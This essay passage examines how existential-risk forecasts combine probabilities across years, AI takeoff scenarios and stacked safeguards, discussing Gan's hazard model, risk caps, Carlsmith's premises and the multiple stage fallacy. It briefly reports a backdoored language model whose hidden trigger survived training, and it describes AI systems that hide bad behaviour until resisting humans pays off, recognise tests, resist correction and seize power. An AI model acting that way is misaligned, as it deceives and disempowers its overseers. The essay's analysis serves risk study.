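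These replies depend on the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Thorstad agrees that the hypothesis would restore the case for astronomical value, but he argues in *High risk, low reward* that it isn't well supported. He told the commenters that assigning a probability to a model is no substitute for an argument that the model is right.

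### Reasons to expect falling risk

Ord's *The Precipice* sets existential security, or lasting low risk, as a goal for humanity. Ord thinks it is achievable because most of today's risk comes from human activity, which people can change. That makes security possible, but it doesn't show that people will achieve it.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on existential risk, makes a stronger prediction. In a 2022 comment that Pablo, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, quotes, Shulman thinks it quite likely that the rate will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gives seven reasons:

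- Wealth and technology will protect people from every kind of natural disaster.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will stop biological threats.
- Advanced technology will let neutral countries withstand a nuclear winter.
- Cheap local production will let economies regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space will survive disasters on Earth.
- Aligned AI will block misaligned AI, along with many other threats.
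- Advanced technology will make stable policies possible, such as AI police that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and the world will probably settle into some stable arrangement.

The list is most convincing for natural disasters and pandemics, where defenders mainly need money and better versions of tools they already have. It is weaker against misaligned AI, because an AI that could defeat humanity on Earth could probably follow it into space. That leaves aligned AI as the main protection, and it will exist only if the AI transition goes well. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also be stable, but it would count as an existential catastrophe.

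The Kuznets curve offers a more general reason to expect a time of perils, and Thorstad considers it the best argument for one, according to *Summary*, a précis of his paper. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version made consumption the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 model answers part of this objection. In that model, better technology raises the yearly rate if people keep giving up the same share of their possible consumption for safety. It still assumes that sacrifices reduce the danger faster than technology increases it, which nobody has shown for AI.

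For the rate to reach one in a million per century, people would also have to reduce the risk from natural hazards, which Ord puts at about one in 10,000 per century. A civilisation that removed every danger of its own making but stayed exposed to nature could expect to last about 10,000 more centuries, rather than a million.

### How much a small chance of safety is worth

A forecaster who doubts the time of perils can still give it some probability and use a mixture. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk has settled at one in a million per century and a 90% chance that it stays at one in six forever. The expected number of further centuries is

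0.1 × 999,999 + 0.9 × 5 ≈ 100,000

The 90% contributes less than five of those centuries. Even a 1 in 200,000 chance of the safe future would double the expected number of centuries from 5 to 10, so anyone who thinks humanity's expected future is short must be extremely confident that humanity won't achieve lasting safety.

Less extreme disagreements have a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that Stern's figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. At 0.1%, humanity can expect 9.5 more centuries, and at 0.01% about 99.5. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect about 55 centuries, whereas averaging the rates first would give only 18.

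The critique also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability that humans will survive for a billion years. His view requires some belief in rates even lower than one in a million per century, because at one in a million the chance of lasting a billion years is only about 1 in 22,000. Even odds would require a rate of about 1 in 14 million per century.

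But expected duration is a poor guide to what will probably happen. In the mixture with an expected duration of 100,000 centuries, humanity is more likely than not to be gone within five centuries. A few extremely long futures make the average so large, which is why Ord warns against relying on average lifetimes.

### Where the danger is and where the long future is

A long expected future doesn't by itself make it valuable to reduce risk now. In the mixture above, the average risk this century is 15%, since 90% of the worlds face a risk of one in six, and the expected future is 100,000 centuries. Removing this century's risk would add only one century on average. In the dangerous worlds, it adds one century because the same danger returns in the next. In the safe worlds, there was almost no risk to remove. Multiplying 15% by 100,000 would give a gain of 15,000 centuries, but that is wrong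 because nearly all the risk is in the dangerous worlds, while nearly all the expected centuries are in the safe ones.

The answer changes if the 10% of worlds with a long future are in danger now. Suppose they face a one-in-six risk this century and a one-in-a-million risk in each later century.

| Possible worlds | Expected further centuries | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
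| All at one in six forever | 5 | 1 |
| 10% already at one in a million, the rest at one in six forever | 100,000 | 1 |
| 10% at one in six this century and one in a million afterwards, the rest at one in six forever | 83,000 | 17,000 |

The two mixtures give similar expected futures, but removing this century's risk is worth about 17,000 times as much in the second. The case for astronomical value depends on a reasonable probability that the danger is both real and temporary. It is both if AI is a step risk and the later dangers are small.

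People must also be able to reduce the danger in those worlds. A one-in-six risk from AI might mean that every developer faces a danger that careful work can shrink, or it might mean a one-in-six chance that alignment is beyond anyone's ability and careful work changes nothing. If effort could remove the risk in only a tenth of the temporarily dangerous worlds and did nothing in the rest, the gain from those worlds would fall from about 17,000 centuries to 1,700.

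## How takeoff speed and alignment tractability link AI risk across years

Whether careful work can reduce the risk from AI depends largely on takeoff speed and on alignment tractability, meaning how much protection safety research provides.

Takeoff speed and alignment tractability carry over from one year to the next. If today's training methods leave a hidden flaw in one advanced system, they will probably leave it in its successor and in systems that other companies train the same way. If AI turns out to be very good at improving itself, every leading company's most dangerous models will arrive close together.

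The two drivers also affect each other, since a fast takeoff leaves less time for safety research. How much that matters depends on how much a month of research achieves.

### Four possible worlds

Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, takeoff is either slow or fast, and each combination has its own constant yearly rate. The probabilities and rates in this table are hypothetical.

| World | Probability | Yearly rate | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years |
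|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment, slow takeoff | 42% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Easy alignment, fast takeoff | 28% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% |
| Hard alignment, slow takeoff | 18% | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| Hard alignment, fast takeoff | 12% | 20% | 89% | over 99.99% |
| Average over the four worlds | | 3.3% | 19% | 39% |

A forecaster who compounded the first-year risk of 3.3% would get 28% after ten years and 81% after fifty, about twice the correct figure. Nearly three quarters of the first-year risk comes from the world with hard alignment and a fast takeoff. But there is only a 12% chance that we live in that world, so it can add at most 12 percentage points to the total risk.

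Ten years without a catastrophe would cut the probability of the most dangerous world from 12% to under 2%, and the estimated risk for the following year from 3.3% to 1.2%. These reductions apply only if AI has been dangerous for all ten years.

The table treats the two drivers as independent. Alignment has a 30% chance of being hard and takeoff has a 40% chance of being fast, so the chance of both is 30% of 40%, or 12%. Suppose instead that hard alignment and fast takeoff tend to come together, so that the probabilities of the four worlds, from top to bottom, are 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%. The overall chances of hard alignment and fast takeoff are still 30% and 40%.

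| | First year | 10 years | 50 years | First-year risk compounded for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers independent | 3.3% | 19% | 39% | 81% |
| Drivers linked | 4.6% | 23% | 38% | 90% |

The link between hard alignment and fast takeoff raises the first-year risk by two fifths but lowers the fifty-year risk by only about 1.1 percentage points. When alignment is hard, the link moves eight points of probability from slow takeoff to fast takeoff. This adds only 1.7 points to the fifty-year risk, because hard alignment would probably lead to catastrophe within fifty years even with a slow takeoff. When alignment is easy, the link moves eight points from fast takeoff to slow takeoff, which lowers the fifty-year risk by 2.8 points.

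In this example, the link therefore matters little to someone who only wants the fifty-year total, but it does matter to someone deciding what to do this decade. It also changes what people can learn from events. If the drivers are independent, learning that takeoff is fast raises the estimated fifty-year risk from 39% to 58%. If they are linked, the same news also makes hard alignment more likely, and the estimate rises to 70%.

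### Why time and tractability work together

Gan's model of AI development shows one way the drivers can interact. It follows one AI company through a takeoff and gives each month a hazard:

monthly hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk of running the current model for a month, k is the step risk for each unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained that month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Knowledge gained in one month lowers the hazard in all later months, so a forecaster who misjudges how productive safety research is will misjudge the hazard in the same direction every month.

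With the usual amount of safety research, the stock of knowledge S after t months is 0.086 × a × t, where a is the productivity of the research relative to Gan's central value. Halving either productivity or time therefore halves S. The next table applies this formula to takeoffs of different lengths.

| Share of the hazard that safety knowledge removes by the end of takeoff | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
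|---|---|---|---|
| Central productivity | 54% | 79% | 95% |
| Half the central productivity | 32% | 54% | 79% |
| A quarter of the central productivity | 18% | 32% | 54% |

This mechanism can produce the fourth world in the earlier table. When takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, a company ends up with little protection because it has little time for alignment work and makes little progress in that time.

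Nobody has measured the central productivity of safety research. Gan derives it from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the same example that gave him the 75% risk at full speed. In that example, good regulation, which Gan treats as a 12-month pause at the start, cuts the risk to about 40%. For the pause to have that effect, a month of ordinary safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

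The 75% is an input to Gan's model and corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) is 75%. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and that the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are between 5% and 10%. In a companion paper, Gan runs the model from both 75% and 25%. Moving compute from serving customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, cuts the 75% to 51% and the 25% to 14%.

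### Learning first

The policy that Gan studies most closely has two stages. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and stops improving its models. The existing model's hazard is only about 0.2% a month. Meanwhile the company's computing power quadruples, so in the second stage it can follow its original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

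The total risk under this policy is 2% at the central productivity and 8% at 69% of that productivity. Gan calls 69% the policy's productivity bound, the lowest productivity at which the policy keeps the hazard below a chosen monthly ceiling. Comparing the 8% with the 75% risk of full-speed development understates the policy's benefit, because the 75% assumes the central productivity. If research were half as productive and the models just as dangerous, full-speed development would carry a 93.5% risk.

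The benefit has a large drawback, because customers get no service from the company for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

In Gan's scenario, no policy lets the company stay under the hazard ceiling and finish on time if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the central value. Running the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. At the central productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the company's compute, or about 17 months in total. A rival limits the available time to 30 months, and 17 months is about 57% of that.

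The low figures also depend on early lessons still applying to later models. If half of the knowledge lost its value during the takeoff, the policy would require research productivity slightly above the central value. This dependence is a serious weakness because much of the worry about advanced AI is that it will behave in ways that weaker systems never did.

### When a slower takeoff is safer

A slow takeoff is always safer in the four-world table, but in Gan's model it can be riskier because it adds months of state risk. In the extreme case where research achieves nothing, limiting research compute so that the takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18 raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

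A pause at the very beginning still lowers the risk by 4.7 points in that case. The first model is fairly safe to run while the company waits, and the extra computing power the company accumulates lets it move through the more dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that a given advance has the same step risk at any speed.

When research does work, Gan values a month of delay by subtracting the hazard of running the current model from the future hazard that research removes. At the start, the future hazard is 1.386, and ordinary research lowers it at a continuous rate of 8.6% a month. That removes 0.119 a month, while running the first model adds 0.002, so the net saving is 0.117. The net saving shrinks as the takeoff goes on and turns negative after about 16 months, because the current model has become dangerous and little future hazard remains for research to reduce.

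The AI Futures Project instead wants most of the delay to come late, when progress is riskiest and more capable AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's calculations, a 12-month pause still does most good at the start even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. If half of the early knowledge also loses its value, the best time to start moves to the tenth month, and the pause cuts the risk by 48 points instead of 45. The case for waiting therefore depends on early safety work going out of date, as well as on later AI being better at research.

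### A cap of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project proposes a monthly cap on the existential risk from each company. To enforce it, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. In the worked example, a regulated risk of 40% over an 18-month takeoff with three companies comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

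Three companies operating for 17 months make 51 company-months. If each carries an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%. Explanations of the same 1% in which the risks are not independent give much lower totals.

| Source of the 1% | Risk after 51 company-months |
|---|---|
| A separate danger for each company in each month | 40% |
| A quarter of possible worlds carry 4% per company-month and the rest carry none | 22% |
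| A new danger each month that would strike all three companies together | 16% |
| One flaw, shared by all three companies, that would cause catastrophe in the first month | 1% |

These totals assume that the companies continue the same kind of activity, which they probably wouldn't under a cap that assessors reapply every month. In the second row, 17 months without a catastrophe would lower the estimate from 1% to 0.16% per company-month, because the dangerous worlds would probably have ended by then. The company would then be well below the cap and may train a more capable model, which could raise the estimate back to 1%.

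If every company always uses its full allowance, each month adds a new 1% risk, even after accounting for what people have learned from surviving so far. The total risk can then reach about 40%, even if the companies' original risks had a common cause. If the 1% were instead an estimate that was never updated, the total would reach 40% only by counting the same uncertainty 51 times.

The total risk also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If regulation stretched it to 30 months, three companies each running a 1% risk a month would carry a total risk of 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require an average of 0.57% per company per month. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the monthly maximum above that average.

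A strict cap can increase the total risk. Gan simulates a company that slows down whenever it would otherwise exceed the cap. If safety research is a quarter as productive as the central value, and full-speed development still carries a 75% risk, the company falls 52 months behind schedule and the risk rises by 20 percentage points. The monthly hazard is lower, but it lasts for so many more months that the total is higher. A limit on the total hazard would avoid this problem, though the company might then be unable to finish.

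This result depends on the assessors' estimates, and their errors could also be shared across companies and months. If they underestimate the risk by a factor of three throughout, the 40% becomes 79%. The AI Futures Project warns that companies will press assessors to call their systems safe. It also calls its own 1% figure enormously high, comparing it with the American aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

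### Common causes across companies

If three companies each carry a 10% risk over a takeoff, their combined risk is 27% if the dangers are independent, but only 10% if all three would fail for the same reason. AI companies have much in common. The AI Futures Project thinks that much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and from algorithms discovered by American researchers. A weakness in a widely used training method could spread in the same way, as could a better safety method, especially if regulators made companies publish some of their safety research, as the group proposes.

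Competition also affects every company at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for commercial leadership, where a catastrophe at any of them destroys the prospects of all three. A company that slows down gives up some of its chance of winning but receives only part of the benefit of the lower risk. If the companies set a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

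Gan set the strength of competition to make the model reproduce an 18-month race, so the model can't show that real companies are racing that fast. Its more useful result is that when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. A binding rule would lower the hazard at all three companies together, and if the rule collapsed, the hazard would rise at all three. Forecasts that treat each company's pace as independent leave out these shared changes.

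Risk doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of companies. In Gan's baseline, the total hazard at a given level of research is the same for any number of companies, although companies race harder when there are more of them. In another version, each company adds a fixed hazard, so the total risk rises as companies join. The second version suits dangers that arise inside a single company, such as careless security. If every company depends on the same doubtful alignment method, a new company adds less risk.

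### How uncertain the drivers are

Published forecasts allow for a takeoff of a few months or of several years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts both when AI will fully automate coding and how quickly superintelligence will follow. According to Gan, the forecast's published median estimates for the length of the period that his own model covers range from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

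Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found a similar division. Most expected AI to progress from a coding assistant to an autonomous developer of AI. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

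Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If so, outsiders might not know that a takeoff had begun, and they would learn less about the danger from a quiet year than insiders would.

In a February 2026 survey of people about to attend a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 respondents agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some respondents pointed out that disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe if the future keeps most of what people value. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do over 90% of today's jobs by 2033.

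Respondents who expected this AI sooner tended to report a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. Even if the 59 respondents were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero.

Even a stronger correlation wouldn't provide the link that a mixture needs. Suppose Ann expects advanced AI in 2030 and Ben expects it in 2045. Ann puts the risk at 50% and Ben puts it at 10%, whatever year it arrives. In a survey of the two, early dates would go with high risk, but neither thinks an early date makes AI more dangerous.

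Comparing people's forecasts can also hide a link between timing and risk. Cara and Dan both give even odds of AI arriving early, and both think the risk is 40% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. They report the same date and the same overall risk of 25%, even though each believes that timing matters a great deal. To build a mixture, a forecaster would have to ask each person for the risk if AI arrives early and the risk if it arrives late.

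The survey also asked when AI would arrive, not how quickly it would improve afterwards. Early arrival leaves more years before 2100 in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so arrival dates and risk estimates would be somewhat correlated even if the yearly danger were the same. The respondents also influence one another. A critic of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them memos by prominent members of the group to read. If the 59 respondents relied on the same sources, they could have made the same mistakes.

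### If the danger keeps returning

Gan's model counts danger only until the end of the takeoff. He reasons that a highly capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues, by contrast, that new models, new developers and continued use keep renewing the risk.

Each new model may have abilities that nobody has tested, and developers who were years behind eventually reach dangerous capability levels too, perhaps with weaker precautions. Even a successful pause can increase later risk. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave much computing power unused, which would allow a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

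Gan's risk estimate depends heavily on the danger ending after the takeoff. By his numbers, the hazard from running the final model after a full-speed takeoff is about 0.6 a month. If the company kept using the model, and safety research went on reducing the hazard by 8.3% a month, the remaining hazard would add up to about 7, five times the hazard of the takeoff itself, and catastrophe would be almost certain. Even a fifteenth of that remaining hazard would raise the total risk from 75% to 84%. Gan does examine versions with continuing danger, but he rescales the hazards so that the total risk at full speed stays at 75%.

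The four-world table is similarly sensitive. Its fifty-year risk of 39% assumes that each world keeps the same yearly rate throughout.

| What happens to the danger | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|
| It ends after five years in the two worlds with a fast takeoff | 26% |
| It continues at the rates in the table | 39% |
| It continues, and new systems add an independent 0.5% every year in all four worlds | 53% |

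A danger can last for years without the risk in each year being independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that no method can reliably control very advanced AI. If so, the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year, and if not, there is no risk. The first-year risk is then 3%. Compounding 3% over fifty years gives 78%, but the correct figure is just under 30%, because the other 70% of cases carry no risk however many new models and companies appear. A forecaster who is certain that reliable control is impossible can compound 10% a year, which makes catastrophe over 99% likely. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from how confident each forecaster is that reliable control is impossible.

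People learn more from surviving a new model if the next one closely resembles it. If ten generations of models use the same alignment method and it keeps working, the eleventh is probably safer than the first seemed. If each generation can do things that earlier ones couldn't, such as recognising a test or resisting correction, the earlier successes are weaker evidence and the risk from each new model is closer to independent. Researchers can already study part of this by checking how well safety results from one generation predict the behaviour of the next.

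## Multiplying over steps and safeguards instead of years

In the yearly model, one bad year is enough for a catastrophe. But many arguments about AI describe a catastrophe that requires several failures together, such as safety training failing, monitoring missing the problem and nobody managing to shut the system down. Forecasters then multiply chances of failure instead of chances of survival, and a shared cause of the failures raises the risk above that product.

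Suppose four safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, and catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.5^4, or about 6%. Now suppose alignment is hard in half of the possible worlds, where each safeguard fails 90% of the time, and easy in the other half, where each fails 10% of the time. Each safeguard still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is

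(0.9^4 + 0.1^4)/2 ≈ 33%

Almost all of this risk comes from the worlds where alignment is hard.

### Why the effect reverses

A shared cause makes it more likely that all four safeguards hold and more likely that all four fail. It makes it less likely that some hold while others fail.

| Catastrophe requires | Independent | Shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in four (like years) | 94% | 67% |
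| Four failures in four (like safeguards) | 6% | 33% |

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a power is never below the power of the average. Multiplying over years gives the chance of surviving all of them, so assuming independence understates survival. But multiplying over safeguards gives the chance that they all fail, so the same assumption understates existential risk.

The chain rule still works if each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. In the example, the first safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, alignment is probably hard, so the second has an 82% chance of failing. If the failures continue, the third has an 89% chance and the fourth a 90% chance, and the product of all four is again 33%. A forecaster who uses 50% for every safeguard ignores the evidence from the earlier failures.

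Some forecasts multiply probabilities over both safeguards and years. Suppose catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail in the same year. In half of the possible worlds, each safeguard has a 30% chance of failing in any year, and in the other half, a 10% chance. Within each world, all failures are independent.

| Method | 1 year | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the average failure rate and assume independence throughout | 0.16% | 15% | 80% |
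| Allow for the link between safeguards, then compound the first-year risk | 0.41% | 34% | 98% |
| Calculate each world separately, then average | 0.41% | 28% | 55% |

Assuming independence throughout underestimates the risk by about half over a century and overestimates it over a thousand years.

### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers have long worried about backups that fail together. In 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

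The simplest method for including such events in a reactor safety analysis is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable every similar component at once, and that the rest are independent. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If their failures were independent, both would fail one time in a million. If β is 10%, both fail about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A third identical pump would barely help, because the common cause would disable it too. A different kind of pump might help more, so plants may use one driven by steam alongside one driven by electricity.

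*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. If a catastrophe requires ten safety techniques to all fail, and each fails 10% of the time, the risk is one in ten billion when the failures are independent, but 10% when the techniques always fail together. With a β of 10%, the risk would be about 1%.

Nobody has measured β for alignment techniques. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to pay for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many, but not all, of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, but they cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a language model. Three standard training methods used together failed to remove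 the trigger.

A fairly unreliable safeguard can reduce risk more than a reliable one if it fails for different reasons than the existing safeguard. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3% risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

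The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the probabilities of six premises to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI with advanced skills, planning and strategic awareness | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
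| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* gives about 5%. Carlsmith considered the numbers uncertain. He gave a range of 0.1% to 40% in the report's discussion and later raised his estimate to about 10%.

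Multiplying these probabilities doesn't assume independence, because they are conditional, but choosing them is hard. To judge the fifth premise, a reader has to imagine a world where alignment has proved difficult, companies have deployed misaligned systems anyway, and those systems have already done great damage. A fast takeoff and weak institutions are both more likely in that world than in an average one.

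The earlier failures could also make people safer. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to prompt product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, which might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. But he notes that fast progress would leave less time for these corrections, and that some systems might behave well until resisting humans was worth the risk.

A reader who conditioned more carefully might raise the probability of the fourth premise to 80% and the fifth to 70%, which would increase the total from 5% to 11%. A reader who expected strong reactions to early incidents might instead lower the probability of the fifth.

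### The multiple stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into stages. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

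The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that a low initial forecast may still have been reasonable. The clearer mistake was to expect a candidate who had passed four difficult stages to have only a 50% chance at each remaining stage.

A mixture of two cases shows how much this can matter. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weaker one, with about a 46% chance at each. His chance of passing the first stage is still 50%, but his chance of passing all six is 6%. If he passes the first four, he is probably a strong candidate, and his overall chance of passing both remaining stages is 59%.

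Yudkowsky describes three mistakes:

- People use unconditional probabilities, or don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages happening.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages.
- They prefer moderate probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the total.

Yudkowsky recommends never using the method. Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's staged estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional and knew of no important alternative route. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine several surprising events and fully take in their implications. But he thought that listing the steps helps people avoid being too optimistic about plans, and noted that businesses estimate sales this way,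 from the share of customers who continue at each step.

Carlsmith makes a similar defence, arguing that refusing to split a claim into parts can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He also considered routes that violate his premises, such as someone building dangerous AI out of curiosity without a strong incentive, and didn't think they made up more than about half of the risk. He would have added only a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't strictly fit. If half of the risk lay outside the premises, his 5% estimate would have to rise to 10%.

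The dispute came up again over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The reviewer, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI in five stages:

- There is a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents.
- Ordinary training then has a 30% chance of leaving them dangerously misaligned.
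- Better alignment methods have a 30% chance of failing to fix this.
- There is a 40% chance that people don't shut the AI down after a warning.
- The AI then has an 80% chance of being able to defeat humanity.

The product is 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog said that these figures were conditional and that splitting a forecast into stages isn't automatically a mistake. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied that a forecaster can call a probability conditional without having conditioned properly. For example, if ordinary training fails in the second stage, alignment is probably harder than expected, so the better methods in the third stage are more likely to fail too. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60% would double the product to 5.2%.

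Harms also applied staged reasoning to years. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, because 99% sounds reasonable for a distant year, arrives at a 63% risk. Choosing plausible-sounding numbers without enough conditioning can therefore make catastrophe look unlikely if the forecaster lists steps towards it, or likely if the forecaster lists years to survive.

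Multiplying the probabilities of stages is valid, and some of the best forecasters do it. The fallacy is using the wrong probabilities or leaving out routes, so critics have to show which stage is wrong. Having many stages is a reason to check the estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too low.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because people ban the research (a cultural plateau). If it does become that powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). AI destroys humanity only if all four fail.

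Their sample forecasters give each of the four stories a chance of success, assuming the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying a forecaster's four chances of failure gives that forecaster's estimate of the risk.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
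| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to keep the risk at or below 5%. (They also calculate a range for a pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance. They put it at 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.)

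Someone who finds the pessimist and the strong optimist equally credible should put the risk at 33%, the average of their totals. Averaging their views on each story first would instead give 6.25%, the same risk as the moderate optimist's.

Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges facing the four stories "structurally independent". That may be true of the arguments, but the outcomes can still share a cause. If AI improves itself very quickly, there will be no technical plateau and less time for a ban, alignment research and oversight. Their formula can account for this, but only if the forecaster lowers the later chances of success accordingly.

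In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) accepts the formula but thinks 6.25% is too low for someone with no view about the stories. People may need aligned AI to oversee other AI, so if alignment fails, some forms of oversight fail too. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on alignment, that chance drops from 50% to 25% when alignment fails, which raises the risk to 9.4%. If a third depends on alignment and another third on a successful ban, the risk is 10.4%.

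These increases follow only if the forecaster ignored the failure of alignment when choosing the original 50%. Cappelen and colleagues define that figure as the chance that oversight works after the other stories have failed, and a forecaster who used their definition has no reason to change it. Grossi also relies on treating unfamiliar possibilities as equally likely, a principle he acknowledges is controversial. Still, he shows how easily a forecaster could supply an unconditional 50% where the formula needs a conditional probability.

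His broader criticism is that such models are linear, with each barrier acting on its own in a fixed order, while accidents in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions. Trying to ban AI, for example, might cut funding for research on controlling it. If someone built powerful AI anyway, oversight would be weaker than if nobody had attempted the ban. A forecaster could allow for this by lowering the chance that oversight works after a failed ban. But the model wouldn't show that the attempted ban had weakened oversight, which a government considering a ban would need to know.

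Grossi also doubts that anyone can allow for unknown survival stories. Adding one with a 50% chance of success lowers the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, and adding four lowers it to 0.39%. As with the multiple stage problem, the answer depends on how many items the forecaster lists.

### Mixing forecasters' answers

A 2022 essay, entered in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. It used a survey of 42 people, who gave probabilities for the stages of a model based on Carlsmith's. A simulation then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts by drawing each stage's answer separately, so one forecast could combine several people's answers.

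The essay summarised the results with the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. The more familiar arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by n.

| How the stages were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
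| Answers drawn from different people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Drawing the answers separately nearly halves the arithmetic mean, although missing survey answers may account for part of the gap. Switching to the geometric mean then cuts the result by a factor of six.

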